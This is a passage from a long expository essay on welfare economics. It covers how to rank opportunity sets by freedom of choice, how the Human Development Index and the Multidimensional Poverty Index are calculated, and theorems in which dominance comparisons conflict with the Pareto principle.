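where pₛ is the probability that the person will have tastes s, and max uₛ(x) is the value, by those tastes, of the best option x in A. Kreps proved that a complete and transitive ranking of sets fits a sum of this kind if it meets two conditions. A larger set is never worse than a smaller one inside it, and if some extra options add nothing to a set, they add nothing to any larger set that contains it.

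In 1995 Arrow suggested using this sum to measure freedom. Options that a person never takes have value on this measure, but only because she might change her mind. If Cora is certain that she will never want heating, then by this measure she loses nothing by being unable to afford it.

### Why three mild axioms lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, tried to measure freedom without using preferences at all. They proposed three axioms:

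- *No choice.* Any two sets with one option each give equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- *Some choice.* Two options together give more freedom than either of them alone.
- *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank.

Suppose the only options are a train, a blue car and a red car.

1. The train alone and the blue car alone give equal freedom, by the no-choice axiom.
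2. Add the red car to both. By independence, the train and the red car give the same freedom as the blue car and the red car. Similar steps make all three pairs equal.
3. The train and the blue car give more freedom than the blue car alone, so every pair beats every single option.
4. Add the red car to both sides of that comparison. All three options together give more freedom than the two cars, and so more than any pair.

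The same reasoning works for any finite number of options, so freedom depends only on how many there are. Pattanaik and Xu called this principle "naive". Van Hees (2004) explains in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that they saw their theorem as a sort of impossibility result, because a second car that differs only in colour plainly adds less to someone's freedom than a train does.

The rule also counts options that nobody would want. Foster adapts an example of Sen's in which one set contains a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and another contains a bad, an awful and a dismal one. The rule ranks the two sets equal, and would rank the second higher if it gained a fourth miserable option. Some choices hardly matter, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of choosing between two equally good washing liquids. Counting ignores both Ben's costly taste and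 Cora's contentment, as Sen would wish. But if Ada can use one taxi firm and Ben can use that firm and the bus, the rule ranks them equal once Ada can use a second taxi firm.

Pattanaik and Xu suspected that the independence axiom was why the ranking ignored how good the options were. Sen blamed the no-choice axiom, since being forced into a terrible life is surely worse than being forced into a good one. Foster tested the axioms by weakening the other two. He assumed only that an extra option never reduces freedom, and that if one set gives at least as much freedom as another, it still does after both gain the same new option. Together with the no-choice axiom, these weaker axioms allow only rules that count options up to some cap. With a cap of three, for instance, a fourth option adds nothing. These rules still ignore quality because of the no-choice axiom.

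Sen's diagnosis addresses the objection about dismal options but not the one about the red car. Someone can accept that a train alone and a blue car alone offer equal freedom, and still think that a red car adds more freedom to the train than to the blue car. That person has to reject independence even in Foster's weak form. The two objections therefore require different changes to the counting rule. Economists still use counting despite both objections. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) adapts it to compare people's freedom under different *mechanisms*, which are rules that turn people's actions into outcomes.

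### Counting what a reasonable person might choose

Leaving out options that a person does not want is risky, because people's preferences can adapt to what is available. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, imagines a man who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government closes the medical schools, and he comes to prefer farming. If only his favourite option counts, the closure made him less free, but he became as free as before once he preferred farming.

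In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu proposed looking instead at the preferences a reasonable person might have. The simplest version counts the options in a set that a reasonable person might pick from it. Hopping to work on one leg therefore doesn't count. Heating counts for Cora whether or not she wants it, and cheap wine counts for Ben even though he would never drink it.

This version has the odd result that adding a better option can reduce measured freedom. Suppose some reasonable people would choose the bus and others a bicycle, so a set with both scores 2. If we add a free car that everyone prefers to either, nobody would choose the bus or the bicycle, and the score falls to 1.

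Foster avoids this by asking which options a set covers. A set covers an option if, for every reasonable preference a person might have, the set contains something at least as good. Suppose some reasonable people prefer the train to either car and others prefer either car to the train. None cares about the cars' colour, and all rank hopping last.

| Set | Number of options | Options someone might pick | Options covered, out of four |
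|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue car | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Train and hopping | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue car and red car | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Train and blue car | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Counting what is covered adds nothing for hopping or for a second car. It ranks the blue car above the train, but only because the original list happened to include two cars. Foster's main ranking places one set above another only if the first set's best option is at least as good as the second's under every reasonable preference, and better under some, so it leaves the train and the blue car unranked.

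If an evaluator allows only one preference, counting what is covered amounts to judging each set by its best option. If she allows every logically possible preference, each option covers only itself, and she is back to plain counting. The ranking therefore depends mostly on which preferences she considers reasonable. Costella notes that any objective standard is controversial. Deriving the reasonable preferences from a person's own deeper values requires knowledge that outsiders, and sometimes the person, don't have.

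Costella thinks actual preferences are enough if the evaluator uses them to find out whether an option helps people express themselves. Someone who becomes a farmer when he could have been a doctor expresses something about his values, but he could not do so if farming were his only option, however much he had come to like it.

### Combining size with quality

Another fix keeps a single preference but also counts the number of options. Foster measures the quality of a set by how many of all the possible options are no better than the best one in the set. Averaging this quality measure with the number of options in the set can give inconsistent results.

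| | Set A: quality, number | Average | Set B: quality, number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 7, 3 | 5 | 5, 4 | 4.5 |
| After both gain an option of quality 8 | 8, 4 | 6 | 8, 5 | 6.5 |

Set A starts ahead of set B, but adding the same excellent option to both puts B ahead. Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu examined rules that avoid such reversals. One rule compares the quality of the best options first and uses number only to break ties, so a thousand good alternatives cannot make up for a slightly worse best option. Another compares number first, so a much better best option cannot make up for having one fewer alternative. A third ranks A above B only when A does at least as well on both quality and number and better on at least one of them.

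In 1991 Sen proposed comparing sets item by item. Set A ranks at least as high as set B if A's best option is at least as good as B's best, its second-best is at least as good as B's second-best, and so on for every option in B. A set of three wonderful options then beats a set of three dismal ones, but adding a fourth dismal option to the second set leaves the two unranked. Foster calculates that, with five options in all, Sen's rule leaves about 15% of comparisons undecided, against about 10% for the rule that requires quality and number to agree. Both shares are modest, but they would grow if people disagreed about which options were better.

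Foster doubts that anyone should adopt these rules without an explanation of why unchosen options matter to a person whose preferences are fixed. He thinks the exercise looks ad hoc without one.

### Measuring how different the options are

In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu addressed the red car problem by sorting similar options into groups and counting the groups. The two cars make one group, and a train and a car make two. Van Hees objects that this method ignores *how* different the options are, so it treats a blue train and a red bus as offering as much freedom as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

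Other economists measured the freedom a set gives by the range its options span. By this measure, a country that lets people express only the most extreme left-wing and right-wing opinions has as much freedom of speech as one that also allows everything in between. Van Hees finds that hard to accept.

He tried to build distance into the 1990 axioms, measuring an option's distance from a set by its distance from the nearest option in that set. If two sets are tied and a new option is added to both, the set from which it differs more should come out ahead. If one set is already ahead, it should stay ahead when the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set. These requirements contradict each other when the options are holidays of one, two, three or four weeks, even though they sound harmless.

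- Start with a one-week holiday alone and a four-week holiday alone, which tie because neither offers a choice. Add a three-week holiday to both. It is further from one week than from four, so {1, 3} moves ahead of {3, 4}. Adding a two-week holiday, which is equally far from both sets, leaves {1, 2, 3} ahead of {2, 3, 4}.
- Start again, but add the two-week holiday before the three-week one. Now {2, 4} moves ahead of {1, 2}, and then {2, 3, 4} is ahead of {1, 2, 3}.

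Van Hees found similar contradictions for several other ways of measuring distance. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe avoided them in *A Theory of Diversity* (2002) by using the features of options instead of the distances between them. An evaluator gives each feature a weight, and a set's score is the total weight of the features that at least one of its options has. Suppose being a car and being a train are worth 3 points each, and each colour of car is worth half a point. Two cars of different colours score 4 together, and the train and the red car score 6.5.

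This handles the red car well, but the evaluator now has to choose the features and their weights, which is the same problem Rawls has with his index. Measuring diversity also doesn't rule out unwanted options, since hopping counts as a large addition because it differs so much from driving.

The same difficulty arises when options are combinations of functionings. In 2004 Xu proposed measuring the freedom a set gives by its volume. Suppose Ada could have up to 4 points of mobility with no warmth, up to 10 points of warmth with no mobility, or any combination on or below the straight line between those limits. Her set is a triangle with an area of 20. The area would be the same if her limits were 10 for mobility and 4 for warmth. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) objects that treating functionings as interchangeable may be too restrictive when people attach different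 importance to them.

### Freedom as physical room to act

Carter would leave both preferences and diversity out of the measurement. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), he measures how free someone is by the physical actions they could perform and which of these they could perform together. On this measure, Ada is less free than Ben because the steps prevent many movements through the city, whether or not she would make them. A second car adds little if it only lets its owner make the same journeys.

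The philosopher Charles Taylor had objected to this kind of measure in 1979 by comparing Britain with communist Albania. Albania banned religion but had few traffic lights, and traffic lights stop far more movements than a ban on worship does. Nobody concludes from this that Albanians were freer. Carter can reply that a government able to suppress religion also closes off many other actions, and that a small freedom can still be very important.

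Van Hees and Wissenburg, in *Freedom and Opportunity*, similarly recommend separating what freedom is from how much a set of options is worth. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, divides the economic literature along these lines. The distinction helps explain why Carter and Sen rank options so differently, but it doesn't help a planner much. A city that can afford either ramps or heating grants, but not both, needs to know which freedom is worth more, and it can't learn that by measuring physical extent.

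### Sugden on opportunity without preferences

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that people have the stable preferences that many of these rules rely on. In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, Sugden (2005) cites evidence that people who face the same choice twice within minutes choose differently about a quarter of the time. In another experiment, participants first considered a payment based on the opening digits of their American social security number, and then named the least they would accept to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those with numbers above the median asked for 60% more.

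Sugden still values being able to act on such preferences. On a hot day he may buy a sweet drink only because of where the shop displayed it, and he is glad that he could. His desire for the drink is unconsidered, but he says that on reflection he wants to live in an economy that lets him satisfy his desires. In *Measuring Opportunity*, he therefore proposes to measure people's opportunity to satisfy preferences *in general*, rather than the preferences they actually have.

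This protects Cora, since she might come to want a warm home. It also means officials don't have to decide what she has reason to want. Sen leaves that question partly to democratic discussion, as Sugden notes in *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire* (2006), which compares Sen's account of opportunity with John Stuart Mill's.

Sugden became more doubtful about measurement itself. The subtitle of Sugden (2003), *Opportunity as a space for individuality*, refers to "the impossibility of measuring it". Sugden (2010) argues in *Opportunity as mutual advantage* that measures based on the contents of an opportunity set miss open-ended opportunities, such as the freedom to start a business, which might lead someone to invent a product that is on nobody's list of options.

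If nobody can measure opportunity, an evaluator can be confident of an improvement only when a person gains options and loses none. Few policies meet that condition once someone has to pay for them. The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli concludes that opportunity is no more reliable or informative than preference as a foundation for welfare economics. His criticism seems fair when the aim is to rank policies, although Sugden is mainly interested in which economic rules people could all accept.

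### Whether more choice makes people better off

Nearly all these rules assume that an extra option does no harm. The best-known evidence against this comes from *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), in which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a jam-tasting stall in a Californian grocery shop. 60% of passing shoppers stopped when 24 jams were on display, and 40% stopped when there were 6. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

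Later experiments gave mixed results. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 of them in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010) and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between experiments. In 2015 Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman found that larger assortments cause more trouble when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult or people don't know what they want. So a long list can hurt, as in the jam experiment, but only in some conditions.

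These conditions are a problem for Kreps's argument, because people who are unsure of their tastes should gain the most from flexibility. They may need time and experience to learn what they want, which a tasting stall doesn't give them.

The experiments mostly measure purchases, satisfaction and regret, so they cannot refute Pattanaik and Xu, who were measuring freedom and did not claim that it makes people happy. Most of the experiments also add options to a set that already has several. A second way of getting across the city would matter far more to Ada than a twenty-fourth jam would to a shopper, and a rule that counts options only up to some cap reflects this better than one that counts them all.

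## Capability measures in official use, from 1990

In 1990 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) introduced the Human Development Index (HDI), the best-known official measure to come out of Sen's work. It combines how long people live, how much schooling they get and what they earn. Statisticians have these data for whole countries, but they can't apply the formal rules for ranking option sets at that scale because no census records everything a person could choose to do.

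### One number for a country

The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq launched the Human Development Index to draw attention away from national income. Sen at first thought a single number was too crude. Ul Haq persuaded him that only another single number could compete with gross national product, and Sen helped design the index.

The 1990 version of the Human Development Index used life expectancy, adult literacy and the logarithm of income per head. UNDP scored each country on each measure by its position between a minimum and a maximum, then took the arithmetic mean of the three scores. The limits for life expectancy came from the best and worst countries at the time, so a country's score could fall just because the top country had improved. UNDP therefore fixed the limits in advance in its *Human Development Report 1994*.

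In 2010 UNDP replaced literacy with years of schooling, and the arithmetic mean with a *geometric mean*, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an arithmetic mean of 0.70, the same as three scores of 0.7, but their geometric mean is 0.62. High scores in two dimensions therefore make up less for a low score in the third.

India is an example of how the calculation works. Open Magazine's *What Does India's New HDI Status Mean?* (2026) gives the country's figures for 2025 from UNDP's latest report.

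| | India | Minimum | Maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 72.5 years | 20 | 85 | 0.808 |
| Expected schooling for a child | 13 years | 0 | 18 | 0.722 |
| Average schooling of adults | 7.3 years | 0 | 15 | 0.487 |
| Income per head | $10,332 | $100 | $75,000 | 0.701 |

The life expectancy score is (72.5 − 20) / (85 − 20). Income uses logarithms, because an extra dollar does less for people as they get richer, so its score is ln(10,332/100) / ln(75,000/100). The two schooling scores average 0.604. The index is then

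(0.808 × 0.604 × 0.701)^(1/3) = 0.699

UNDP published 0.700, and the small difference comes from rounding in the inputs. An arithmetic mean would have given 0.704.

India's score of 0.700 is exactly the minimum for UNDP's "high human development" group, which India had never been in before. But a difference in the third decimal place means little. The Indian politician Kamlesh Bhagatkar (2026), in *India Enters the High Human Development Group at 0.700*, points out that India gained only 0.001 in the last year, while UNDP has revised its figure for 2023 from 0.685 to 0.692.

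### What the index pays for a year of life

Any index that combines longevity with income implies a rate of exchange between them. Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, worked it out in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). With the geometric mean, the rise in annual income per head that makes up for losing one year of life expectancy is approximately

Y × ln(Y/m) / (L − 20)

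where Y is income per head, m is the minimum on the income scale and L is life expectancy. Zimbabwe in the 2010 report had an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47, and the minimum was then $163. The formula gives about 50 cents, and Ravallion's own figure was 51. In the richest countries he found a value of almost $9,000.

Zimbabwe's figure is so low because its income was close to the minimum, which put its income score close to zero. The three scores are multiplied together, so a tiny increase in one that is close to zero raises the product a great deal. With an arithmetic mean, a year of life would have been worth about a tenth of income everywhere, or $18 in Zimbabwe. A change meant to stop countries neglecting one dimension had therefore sharply reduced the value placed on survival in the poorest of them. Health care in such a country could collapse and its score could still rise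 with slight economic growth.

Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who worked on the 2010 report, replied in *The HDI 2010* (2011) that Ravallion was treating the index as if it set a monetary value on lives. Income matters in the index only for what it lets people do, and a dollar lets a very poor person do far more. That explains why the dollar value of a year of life should be lower in poor countries, but not why it should be as low as 51 cents. Ravallion pointed out that an index could avoid this result and still penalise unevenness across components if it scaled down large values before adding the components.

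UNDP lowered the minimum income to $100 in its 2011 report, which would raise the Zimbabwean figure to about $3.70. On today's scale the formula gives roughly $910 for India and, with data for 2023, $7,200 for Iceland. Each figure is about a tenth of income, so the problem now mainly affects countries near the bottom of the income scale.

### Counting deprivations person by person

The HDI describes a country's averages, so it cannot compare Ada with Cora. UNDP publishes a second version that adjusts for inequality, which lowers India's score by 30%. But it adjusts health, education and income separately, so if half of a population is ill and half is unschooled, the result is the same whether or not these are the same people.

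In *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2011), Sabina Alkire and James Foster proposed a method that starts with each person's deprivations and so shows where they overlap.

1. Choose a list of indicators and set a *deprivation cut-off* for each, such as having no electricity.
2. Give each indicator a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
3. Add up the weights of the indicators on which a person is deprived. This is their deprivation score.
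4. Count a person as poor if their score reaches a second cut-off.
5. Multiply the share of people who are poor, H, by the average score among the poor, A.

Since 2010 UNDP and a research group at Oxford have used this method for the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), with a second cut-off of one third. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) gives nutrition, child mortality, years of schooling and school attendance a weight of 1/6 each. Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and assets count for 1/18 each.

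Here are four invented people from different households:

| | Deprived in | Score | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver | Nutrition, school attendance, fuel, sanitation | 8/18 | Yes |
| Farmer | Years of schooling, all six living standards | 9/18 | Yes |
| Driver | Nutrition, fuel, sanitation | 5/18 | No |
| Teacher | Nothing | 0 | No |

Half of them are poor, so H is 0.5. The average score of the weaver and the farmer, A, is 0.472, and the index is 0.5 × 0.472 = 0.236. If the farmer gets electricity, H stays the same but A falls to 0.444, and the index falls to 0.222. A government judged only by the number of poor people would get no credit for that connection. But even under this method, it would get no credit for giving the driver a clean stove, because the index leaves out the deprivations of everyone below the second cut-off.

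By this measure, 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries are poor. That is 51.5 million more than in the previous update and the first rise since the index began, according to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026).

The surveys record most deprivations by household. If one member is undernourished, everyone in the household counts as deprived in nutrition. In Khader's example, a woman eats less so as not to lose her husband's support. She and her husband would count as equally deprived in nutrition, although only she is hungry.

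### Who chose the weights

Arrow asked Rawls how to weigh one good against another. UNDP mostly answers with equal weights, for the three dimensions of the HDI and for the three of the MPI. Even equal weights imply rates of exchange. In the MPI, the death of a child in the past five years counts as much as lacking electricity, clean fuel and a decent toilet combined. Ravallion thought that experts should not settle such questions for poor people. Nussbaum would presumably object to any rate of exchange.

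Alkire and Maria Emma Santos tested the effect of giving one dimension half the weight and the others a quarter each, and found that most comparisons between countries came out the same way. But the weights can still change who counts as poor. If health gets half the weight in the example, the driver's score rises from 5/18 to exactly one third. With no change in anyone's life, the driver becomes poor and the poverty rate rises from 50% to 75%.

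Ravallion would rather publish the separate figures and leave readers to weigh them. UNDP already does some of this. With its *Human Development Report 2026*, it launched a separate index of people's relationship with nature, on which countries with low and very high HDI scores do almost equally well. But separate averages have the same defect as the inequality-adjusted HDI, since they don't show whether the families without clean water are also the ones whose children are out of school. Finding that out requires looking at all the indicators together for each household. Weights are unavoidable only when deciding which of those households are poorest.

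Governments can choose the weights in public. Mexico adopted an official multidimensional measure in 2009. It took its indicators from the social rights in Mexican law and weighted those rights equally, on the ground that no right ranks above another. This is close to Sen's view that the weights should be chosen through public discussion. Other economists would take the weights from each person's own preferences, as measures of equivalent income do.

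### Achievements in place of options

Neither index measures capability in Sen's sense. Life expectancy and nutrition are achieved functionings, so a fasting person would look the same as a starving one in the data. Income isn't a functioning, but Sudhir Anand and Sen defended its place in the HDI as a stand-in for the many capabilities that health and education statistics don't reflect.

The usual reply is that, for severe deprivation, what people achieve is a good enough guide to the options they had, because hardly anyone with a real alternative chooses to drink dirty water or lose a child. That seems right for most of the MPI's indicators. It works less well for schooling past the basics, since some people who could stay in school would rather leave.

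Another approach is to ask people what they are able to do. Hareth Al-Janabi, Terry Flynn and Joanna Coast published a questionnaire for this purpose, ICECAP-A, in 2012. They drew up its five questions after long interviews with adults in Britain about what mattered in their lives. The questions cover

- feeling settled and secure
- love, friendship and support
- being independent
- achievement and progress
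- enjoyment and pleasure.

Each has four possible answers. For independence, these run from being able to be completely independent to being unable to be independent at all.

Flynn and colleagues surveyed 413 people to get the weights for *Scoring the ICECAP-A Capability Instrument* (2015). Each respondent saw a series of imaginary situations, with one answer filled in for every question, and picked the best and worst thing about each situation. Suppose a situation combines plenty of friendship with very little independence. If most people name the friendship as best and the lack of independence as worst, the first answer gets a high value and the second a low one. The researchers used many such choices to estimate a value for every answer, on a scale from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability). Security and friendship each account for about 22% of the scale, and the other three attributes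 for about 18% each. A step up from the lowest answer adds more value than a step up to the highest.

These weights come from the public, which answers part of Ravallion's objection, but they are still averages. The researchers found signs of two groups with different priorities, yet someone who cares far more about independence than friendship gets the same weights as everybody else, just as she would if Rawls's representative member set them.

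The questionnaire picks up things that the official indexes miss. None of the three people in the city would be poor by the global MPI, which has no indicator for warmth or for getting about. In ICECAP-A, Ada can report that she is independent in only a few things, and Ben's unmet taste for wine would lower his score for enjoyment. But if Cora has stopped expecting a warm home, she may well answer that she feels settled and secure in every area of her life, so Sen's objection to satisfaction surveys applies here too. And because ICECAP-A has a separate question for each capability, it can't show which of them a person could have together.

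Official use of such questionnaires has been limited so far. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which judges whether treatments are worth their cost, mostly uses health measures, but its guidance has allowed capability measures in evaluations of social care.

### Three rankings compared

Some countries rank very differently depending on the measure. In the table, the HDI and income ranks come from UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025*, which covers 193 countries and uses data for 2023. The satisfaction ranks come from the *World Happiness Report* of the same year, which covers 147 countries and averages answers from 2022 to 2024.

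| | HDI | Income per head | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 1 | 13 | 3 |
| Norway | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Germany | 5 | 18 | 22 |
| Türkiye | 51 | 52 | 94 |
| Kuwait | 52 | 23 | 30 |
| Costa Rica | 62 | 68 | 6 |

Rich countries tend to do well on all three measures, and very poor countries tend to do badly. IceNews' *Iceland, Norway and Denmark make top five most developed societies* (2026) reports that Iceland and Norway are still first and second in the 2026 HDI. Finland, which came first for satisfaction, is 12th.

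Türkiye is ahead of Costa Rica on income and the HDI but 88 places behind it on satisfaction. The survey asks people to place themselves on a ladder whose top step is the best possible life *for them*, so part of the gap may come from what people in each country think possible. Part may also come from things the HDI leaves out, such as friendship, safety and political freedom. Resignation to hardship is not a very convincing explanation of Costa Rica's higher satisfaction, because its people live to 80.8 on average, over three years longer than people in Türkiye.

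The comparison with Kuwait raises a problem for the HDI. Costa Ricans live slightly longer than Kuwaitis, their adults have had more schooling and their children can expect more. Kuwait ranks ten places higher only because its income per head is more than twice as large. If income is a means and the other three figures record what people achieve with their means, Costa Rica is ahead by Sen's dominance test, which needs no weights. UNDP could reply that Kuwaitis' extra income buys capabilities that the other figures don't capture, but it would have to measure those capabilities to check this.

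## Theorems that set non-utility measures against unanimous preference, 1979 to 2013

From 1979, economists and philosophers found that dominance between people conflicts with the weak Pareto principle when those people have different priorities. Dominance, which put Costa Rica ahead of Kuwait, looks like the safest comparison an evaluator can make. In a passage that Fleurbaey quotes, Sen wrote that people can recognise an improvement by dominance "without waiting to get agreement on the relative weights".

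### When goods go to the wrong people

Ivy and Jon live on fish and bread. Ivy much prefers fish and ranks her options by 4f + b, where f and b are the numbers of baskets of fish and bread. Jon prefers bread and ranks his by f + 4b. The scores in the table show only each person's order of preference.

| | Ivy's fish, bread | Her score | Jon's fish, bread | His score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome y | 2, 6 | 14 | 6, 2 | 14 |
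| Outcome x | 5, 1 | 21 | 1, 5 | 21 |
| y with the owners swapped | 6, 2 | 26 | 2, 6 | 26 |

1. Ivy and Jon both prefer x to y, so by weak Pareto x is better.
2. If they swapped bundles in y, each would have more fish and more bread than in x. By dominance, the swapped version of y is better than x.
3. An evaluator who looks only at the goods, and not at who owns which, must rank y and its swapped version equal. In both, one person has (2, 6) and the other has (6, 2).
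4. So y is better than x, which contradicts step 1.

Step 3 looks suspicious because Ivy and Jon would both gain from the swap. But an evaluator who counts only goods cannot take that into account. UNDP's figures, for example, include no data on people's preferences.

Rawls's difference principle has the same problem with any index that weights the goods in the same way for everyone. If fish and bread count equally, each person has 8 in y and 6 in x, so the principle ranks y above x. Other weights give the same ranking, because each bundle in x has less of both goods than one of the bundles in y. Fleurbaey credits Allan Gibbard with noticing this kind of conflict in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1979), which replaced the index with a partial ordering of people's prospects. Using a partial ordering doesn't by itself avoid the conflict, since dominance is a partial ordering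 too.

Sen could accept the result, because he had already rejected the Pareto principle as a universal rule. But his reason for rejecting it came from the liberal paradox, in which the Prude wanted to control what somebody else read. It doesn't apply to Ivy and Jon, who care only about their own food. Counting functionings instead of goods doesn't avoid the result, because two people could disagree in the same way if f stood for mobility and b for warmth.

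### Who is better off than whom

Fleurbaey produced the conflict without the swap, and without ranking whole outcomes at all. He asked only which of two people is better off. With the same four bundles:

- Ivy with (2, 6) is better off than Jon with (1, 5), because she has more of both goods.
- Jon with (1, 5) is better off than he would be with (6, 2), because he prefers it.
- Jon with (6, 2) is better off than Ivy with (5, 1), because he has more of both goods.
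- Ivy with (5, 1) is better off than she would be with (2, 6), because she prefers it.

By the end of the list, Ivy with (2, 6) is better off than herself. Fleurbaey proved that such a cycle exists whenever two people disagree about how to rank even one pair of bundles, as long as slightly larger and smaller bundles are also possible, so people would have to agree about every pair to rule it out.

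This is a problem for what Sen called the *intersection approach*, under which an evaluator makes only those comparisons that come out the same under every set of weights people might reasonably use, as when the citizens agreed that Ada was worse off than Cora. Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, proved that this approach conflicts with the Pareto principle unless everyone has identical preferences. Narrowing the range of weights makes conflicts rarer but removes them only when a single set of weights is left.

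Pattanaik and Xu showed in 2007 that the problem arises whenever an evaluator ranks two bundles in opposite orders for two people, whether or not the rankings reflect those people's preferences. The result assumes that comparisons are transitive and that tiny changes in a bundle don't reverse them. If France and the United States give capabilities different weights, as Sen thought they reasonably might, an evaluator who respects both sets of weights can't also hold that a French person with more of every functioning than an American is always better off.

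Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *Liberal Resourcism*, explain that dominance goes wrong because it is less neutral than it looks. Suppose one person has 100 oranges and 1 apple, and cares almost exclusively for apples. Another has 99 oranges and no apples, and cares almost exclusively for oranges. The first has more of both fruits but hardly any of what she wants. Calling her better off means judging her by the orange lover's priorities.

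Egalitarians run into a related problem over transfers. It seems safe to say that things improve when someone who has more of everything gives something to someone who has less, so long as the giver still has more of everything afterwards. Fleurbaey and Alain Trannoy showed in 2003 that this principle also conflicts with Pareto. Ivy and Jon can illustrate it, with each row better than the one above:

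| Ivy's fish, bread | Her score | Jon's fish, bread | His score | Why it is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7 | 23 | 1, 5 | 21 | (starting point) |
| 3, 7 | 19 | 2, 5 | 22 | Ivy has more of both and gives Jon some fish |
| 5, 1 | 21 | 7, 4 | 23 | Both prefer it |
| 5, 2 | 22 | 7, 3 | 19 | Jon has more of both and gives Ivy some bread |
| 4, 7 | 23 | 1, 5 | 21 | Both prefer it |

After two transfers from the person with more to the person with less, and two changes that everyone wanted, they are back where they began. In each transfer, the giver gave up the food they valued more.

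### How much of dominance survives

An evaluator can still rely on dominance when the gap is wide enough. Suppose she ranks Ivy or Jon above the other only if that person has at least four times as much of both goods. For any bundle, neither person's formula gives more than four times the other's score. So whoever has four times as much of both goods also scores at least as high by their own formula as the other does by theirs. All such comparisons then fit a single ranking, by people's own scores, and can't form a cycle. People with more sharply opposed priorities would need a wider gap. Most comparisons between very rich and very poor people can probably still be made this way, but Costa Rica's lead over Kuwait in life expectancy and schooling is much too small to qualify.

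Tungodden and Vallentyne look for a rule that respects each person's own ranking and is neutral between people. They propose that if two people's preferences have the same structure, with different goods in the same roles, matching bundles make them equally well off. Ivy's preferences are a mirror image of Jon's, so Ivy with (5, 1) is as well off as Jon with (1, 5), and Ivy with (2, 6) is as well off as Jon with (6, 2). On this rule both are better off in x than in y, as they both think.

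The rule is consistent, but an evaluator could rarely use it. If Jon wanted bread only to eat with an equal amount of fish, his preferences would no longer mirror Ivy's, and the rule would not compare Jon and Ivy. Tungodden and Vallentyne admitted that few people may have preferences that mirror each other. They considered several ways of extending the rule and thought none promising.

Fleurbaey found the same conflict for sets of options, which a capability theorist might say we should compare instead of the fixed bundles in these examples. One set dominates another if, for every option in the second, the first has an option with more of everything. Fleurbaey grants that a badly composed set is less of a misfortune than a badly composed bundle, because its owner still has some choice. But people also have preferences about what their sets contain. Ivy may well prefer a narrower set with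 plenty of fish to a wider one that contains mostly bread, and Fleurbaey sees no reason to ignore her preference.

### Kaplow and Shavell's penny

Dominance is one use of facts other than utility. In 2001 Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell published a proof aimed at all such uses, including the view that social decisions should focus on capabilities. In *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (2000), they explain the argument using *corrective justice*, the principle that wrongdoers should compensate their victims.

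1. In the fair regime, wrongdoers compensate their victims. In the unfair regime, they pay higher fines instead, and social insurance looks after the victims. Everyone is equally well off in both. Anyone who gives corrective justice weight of its own must rank the fair regime higher in some case like this.
2. Now suppose the unfair regime also saves a penny per person in administrative costs and shares out the money. It is no less unfair than before and the saving is tiny, so the fair regime still ranks higher.
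3. But everyone is a penny better off in the cheaper unfair regime, so by weak Pareto it is better than the fair one.

The same goes for the ramps if nobody, including Ada, cares whether the buses have them. A planner who would still build them at a cost of a penny to each person violates weak Pareto.

The second step relies on *continuity*, the assumption that a small enough change in some good cannot overturn a strict ranking. The law professor Howard Chang rejects it. His *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) gives everyone a right to the fair outcome, which they can waive only unanimously. If they would all rather have the penny, they waive the right, and the unfair regime then ranks above the fair one. But anyone who would lose by the change can insist on the fair outcome.

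Chang points out that continuity would also exclude some rules that use only utility, such as leximin. Leximin ranks utilities of (3, 9) above (3, 5) because the worst-off people are tied and the better-off person has more in the first pair. But if the second pair rises slightly to (3.01, 5.01), leximin ranks it first because its worst-off person now has more. Since leximin considers only utility, a condition that excludes it can't be a fair test of whether someone cares about more than utility.

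Kaplow and Shavell answered that on Chang's view a gain of a billionth of a cent per person outweighs any amount of unfairness, so fairness has hardly any weight. Chang replied in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* that this happens only when everybody gains. Suppose the Lewd also enjoys seeing the Prude poor. An evaluator who adds up satisfaction might cut the Prude's share of the wealth to please the Lewd, but under Chang's rule the Prude can insist on an equal share. This seems a good answer, especially since Kaplow and Shavell accept that one legal rule will rarely make everyone better off than another.

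Kaplow and Shavell also have an argument that doesn't use continuity. Suppose every driver is as likely to cause an accident as to be hurt in one, and everyone is alike in all other relevant ways. A rule that raises total wellbeing then raises everyone's by the same amount, so choosing a different rule for the sake of fairness makes every driver worse off. This is a serious problem for people who would insist on corrective justice whatever the drivers wanted, but not for Chang's view, under which the drivers would waive their right.

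Oddly, under Chang's proposal the ranking of two outcomes can depend on whether a third is available. One example is the choice between the Prude reading the novel and nobody reading it.

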